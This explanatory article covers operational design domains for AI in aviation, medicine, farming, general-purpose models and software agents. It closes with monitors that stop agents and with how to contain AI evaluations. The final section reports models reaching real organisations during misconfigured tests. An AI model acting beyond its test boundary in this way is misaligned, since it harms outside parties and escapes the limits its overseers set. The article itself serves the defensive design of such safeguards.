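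Engineers still have to translate one domain into the other, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this. In the landing example, they would have to record the camera's field of view, the image width and the 10-pixel minimum together. Otherwise, a colleague who later shrinks the images further to speed up the software may not realise that this also shortens the network's range.

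EASA's guidelines also require an applicant to show that the constituent's ODD is complete, but according to Stefani and colleagues (2026), there is no standard engineering method for doing so. Whether a dataset appears to cover the ODD can depend on how finely developers divide the ODD's ranges. The runway detector's approach cone, for example, has six ranges. If developers divide each range into three bands, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the dataset's 7,868 images inside the cone could cover them all. With ten bands per range, there are a million combinations, and the same images could cover less than 1% of them.

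Aircraft already measure their height, position and attitude, so they can check many limits without new sensors. Problems in the image itself are harder to detect. The runway monitors, even when combined, missed more than half of the detector's errors.

The fallback depends on who is on board. A pilot can break off the landing, climb away and try again with other instruments. But EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

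EASA's latest draft guidance extends to what it calls advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Without a pilot, the aircraft has to fly the whole fallback itself. It reaches its minimal risk condition only on the ground, so if the backup landing system uses the same camera, climbing away from fog only postpones the problem.

These requirements are not yet settled. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It published the draft guidance on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA's September conference paper still described both as proposals. Until formal rules exist, applicants can prepare for approval with the 2024 edition of the guidance, which EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed.

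### Medicine: a domain with a gap

The ODD of the tumour detector mentioned earlier has a hole in the middle, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to the limits of its training data. With ∨ for "or", its age limits are

(40 ≤ age ≤ 45) ∨ (65 ≤ age ≤ 85).

A program can check this formula easily, but a monitor that stores only the lowest and highest permitted ages would wrongly accept everyone aged 46 to 64.

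Some statistical monitors would fail in the same way. Suppose half the training patients were about 42 and the other half about 75. Their average age would be about 58.5, so a monitor that measures distance from the average would treat a 58-year-old as very typical, although the training data included nobody of that age. A monitor that rejects only the most extreme values would accept this patient too. The anchor method described earlier, which builds a domain around recorded cases, can exclude the ages between the two groups.

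If tests on new images showed that the program also works for patients aged 46 to 64, the developer could extend the ODD to include them.

Even a simple age limit depends on an adjacent system, the hospital's patient records. Suppose the records software replaces a missing date of birth with 1 January 1950. In late 2026, every such patient would appear to be 76 and pass the check. The software should send "unknown" instead, so that staff can find out the patient's age before anyone relies on the result.

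A new scanner can cause a failure that checking patients' ages would not reveal, because it changes the pixel values even when the patients stay the same. This is a covariate shift, like the one between day and night driving.

In an invented example, a program scores each scan and flags those above 2. Scores average 0 for healthy patients and 3 for patients with tumours, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new scanner then lowers every score by 0.5. The table shows the effect on 10,000 patients, 50 of whom have tumours.

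| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 42 | 35 |
| Tumours missed | 8 | 15 |
| False alarms | 226 | 62 |
| Patients flagged | 268 | 97 |

The staff would first notice that false alarms had fallen by almost three-quarters, and might well take this for an improvement. The additional missed tumours could go unnoticed until the patients became ill. Comparing AUROC values would not reveal the problem either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every score falls by the same amount.

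The number of flagged patients would give an earlier warning, because the hospital has that figure without waiting for diagnoses. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would restore the original results. A real change of scanner might affect some patients' scores more than others, in which case a new threshold would not be enough.

A developer can reduce this risk by listing the permitted scanner models and software versions in the ODD. The program could then reject any image from equipment it has not been tested with. However, a routine update to a scanner's software would put all its scans outside the ODD until somebody repeated the tests.

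When the program rejects a scan, a clinician can read it unaided. Giving no answer is safe if a clinician is available soon, because there is no moving vehicle to control. But suppose a hospital takes 400 scans a day, of which radiologists read 100 and the program handles 300. If an update disables the program, the backlog grows by 300 scans a day and reaches 1,500 after five working days. As with the overloaded assistance centre in San Francisco, one cause takes every case out of the domain at once.

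### Farming: work that changes the field

Much of the road taxonomy applies to farm vehicles, but they drive in order to do another job, such as tilling or harvesting, that changes the field. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, keep the road categories of scenery, environment and dynamic objects and add a fourth for the agricultural process.

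The new category contains condition-dependent variables. Each one has a starting value, a trigger and an end value.

| Start | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble field | A cultivator passes over it | Cultivated field |
| Crop 70 cm high | A cutter bar reaches it | Crop 20 cm high |

With these variables, a developer can check whether one job leaves the field ready for the next. In another of their examples, an autonomous cultivator may work only on stubble up to 15 centimetres high. If a harvester, working as intended, cut the crop to 20 centimetres, the whole field would be outside the cultivator's ODD before the cultivator arrived.

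A machine's own work can also take it out of its domain. Felske and colleagues count dust from farm work as an environmental condition. On dry soil, a cultivator could raise enough dust to reduce visibility below the permitted minimum. It can stop until the dust settles, but it will raise more when it starts again, so it may have to work more slowly or wait for damper soil.

Their framework excludes anything the ODD does not mention, but it includes every variety of what the ODD does mention unless the developer adds a restriction. For example, "tractor" covers all tractors until the developer limits it to those under 200 kilowatts. This keeps the specification short, but a broad term can admit conditions that nobody considered.

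Felske and colleagues look for such conditions by comparing the ODD with written scenarios. Their first draft of the ODD lets the cultivator work on stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling.

| Scenario | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A field in the foothills of the Austrian Alps | The draft sets no limit on slope | Exclude slopes above 10% |
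| A pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field | The draft excludes falling snow but not snow on the ground | Exclude snow-covered and frozen soil |
| A very tall person stands partly hidden behind crop residue | The software might classify the person as a tree | Exclude people 2 metres tall or more |
| Cultivation in dense fog at twilight | The draft sets no limit on visibility | Set a minimum visibility |

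They also narrow the area from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European environment would be too complex.

Excluding tall people from the tractor's ODD would not protect them. If the software classifies a tall man as a tree, it cannot detect that his presence has taken the tractor outside its ODD, and the farmer has no practical way to keep tall walkers off a footpath. The exclusion would help only if the tractor stopped for every upright object that was not on its map, or if somebody fenced off the field. Felske and colleagues invented the software's weakness to illustrate their framework, but developers of other systems could make the same mistake whenever they exclude something their sensors cannot recognise.

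Stopping is a better fallback in a field than on a motorway. Farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less. A tractor that starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 3 metres per second squared stops from 20 km/h in about 8 metres, and there is usually no traffic behind it.

Its width can make even a slow movement dangerous, though. Felske and colleagues mention that a towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide. Suppose a tractor pulling a 48-metre sprayer turns at 10 km/h around a circle with a radius of 12 metres. The outer end of the sprayer's arm is 36 metres from the centre of the circle, so it moves three times as fast, at 30 km/h. With the same delay and braking, the tractor stops in under 3 metres, but the end of the arm travels 8 metres in that time. Limiting the tractor's speed is therefore not enough, and its sensors also need to cover the ground 24 metres to each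 side.

### General-purpose AI: who is asking, and what for?

A general-purpose AI model can write a poem, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. In March 2023, Heidy Khlaaf proposed an ODD for such models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. She argues that without an ODD, a model has too many possible applications for its risks to be tractable to evaluate. Her taxonomy has five categories.

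| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance, education |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the model uses, people who check its output |
| Vector (a route through which harm can arise) | Training data, sensors, interfaces, maintenance |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, tools, money |

Khlaaf lists 17 applications, eight kinds of user or agent, and 19 protected characteristics, which alone give 17 × 8 × 19 = 2,584 combinations. Restricting the system to one application leaves 152. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital could define a narrow domain for a service that drafts discharge letters, even though the underlying model can also do unrelated tasks.

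These categories help people assess risks before deployment, the focus of *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. They are much less useful as limits for a running system to check. A question about a child's maximum dose of a painkiller might come from a nurse, a worried parent or a novelist. If all three type the same words, a monitor that examines only the text can't tell them apart. The service needs other evidence, such as a staff login. A hospital can require one, but a public chatbot usually has to rely on what users say about themselves.

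Having a person check the answers does not necessarily solve this. Khlaaf objects that developers often don't specify what that person is supposed to do, which obscures the risk. Her taxonomy separates roles such as correcting errors, justifying decisions and taking responsibility for them. It also includes a "warm body" role, which does not sound like an effective safeguard.

### Tools and unfinished tasks

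The proposal predates the widespread use of AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. Each tool connects the model to an adjacent system that somebody else may change. Suppose an agent deletes duplicate customer records from a database where deleted records can be restored for 30 days. The database's supplier then changes the delete command to erase records permanently. The agent receives the same requests and issues the same commands as before, but records it deletes by mistake can no longer be restored.

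An ODD for the agent could list the permitted tools and their versions, as a medical ODD can list scanners. Software outside the model could then check every command against the list. Tools and versions are much easier to check than the purpose of a request, although the check would not detect a change the supplier made without updating the version number.

Deciding when to stop is harder. In another invented example, an agent is paying 500 employees when a monitor stops it after 300 payments. The other 200 go unpaid, and if somebody restarts the task from the beginning, the first 300 are paid twice. It would have been safe to stop the agent before the first payment or after the last.

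Databases handle a similar problem by grouping changes so that all of them take effect or none do. An agent's tools could do the same for some tasks, but they can't undo an email that a customer has already read. The rule that Brettin and colleagues proposed for remote driving suggests that, as a more general precaution, an agent should begin a step only if it can finish or undo it without outside help.

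False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of 100 steps runs without an unnecessary stop is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm during a long task rises to about 90%. A monitor that seems accurate on single questions may therefore interrupt most long tasks, sometimes when stopping does harm.

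Hawkins and colleagues describe "safe modes" in which a satellite that has lost contact with the ground turns its solar panels towards the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. An agent could have a similar fallback, in which it starts nothing new, finishes or undoes its current step, saves a record of its progress and waits for a person. But a waiting agent can still miss a deadline, and the 200 employees would still be unpaid.

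### When a test is not closed off

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An evaluation that lets a model take actions should have an unusually clear boundary, because the model should affect only the systems that belong to the test. That boundary depends on both the model's behaviour and how people configure the test environment, which is an adjacent system.

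A model's information about its environment often comes mainly from its instructions. If they describe a closed exercise but the configuration allows access to outside systems, the model may treat a real organisation as a realistic part of the test. The model might detect signs that the organisation is real, but testers cannot rely on that.

A separate program can block the model from connecting to any address that is not on a list of test machines. This check does not depend on whether the model has correctly identified its surroundings. People can also misconfigure the blocking program, so before each evaluation they should try to connect from the test environment to a harmless outside address they control, and start only if the attempt fails.
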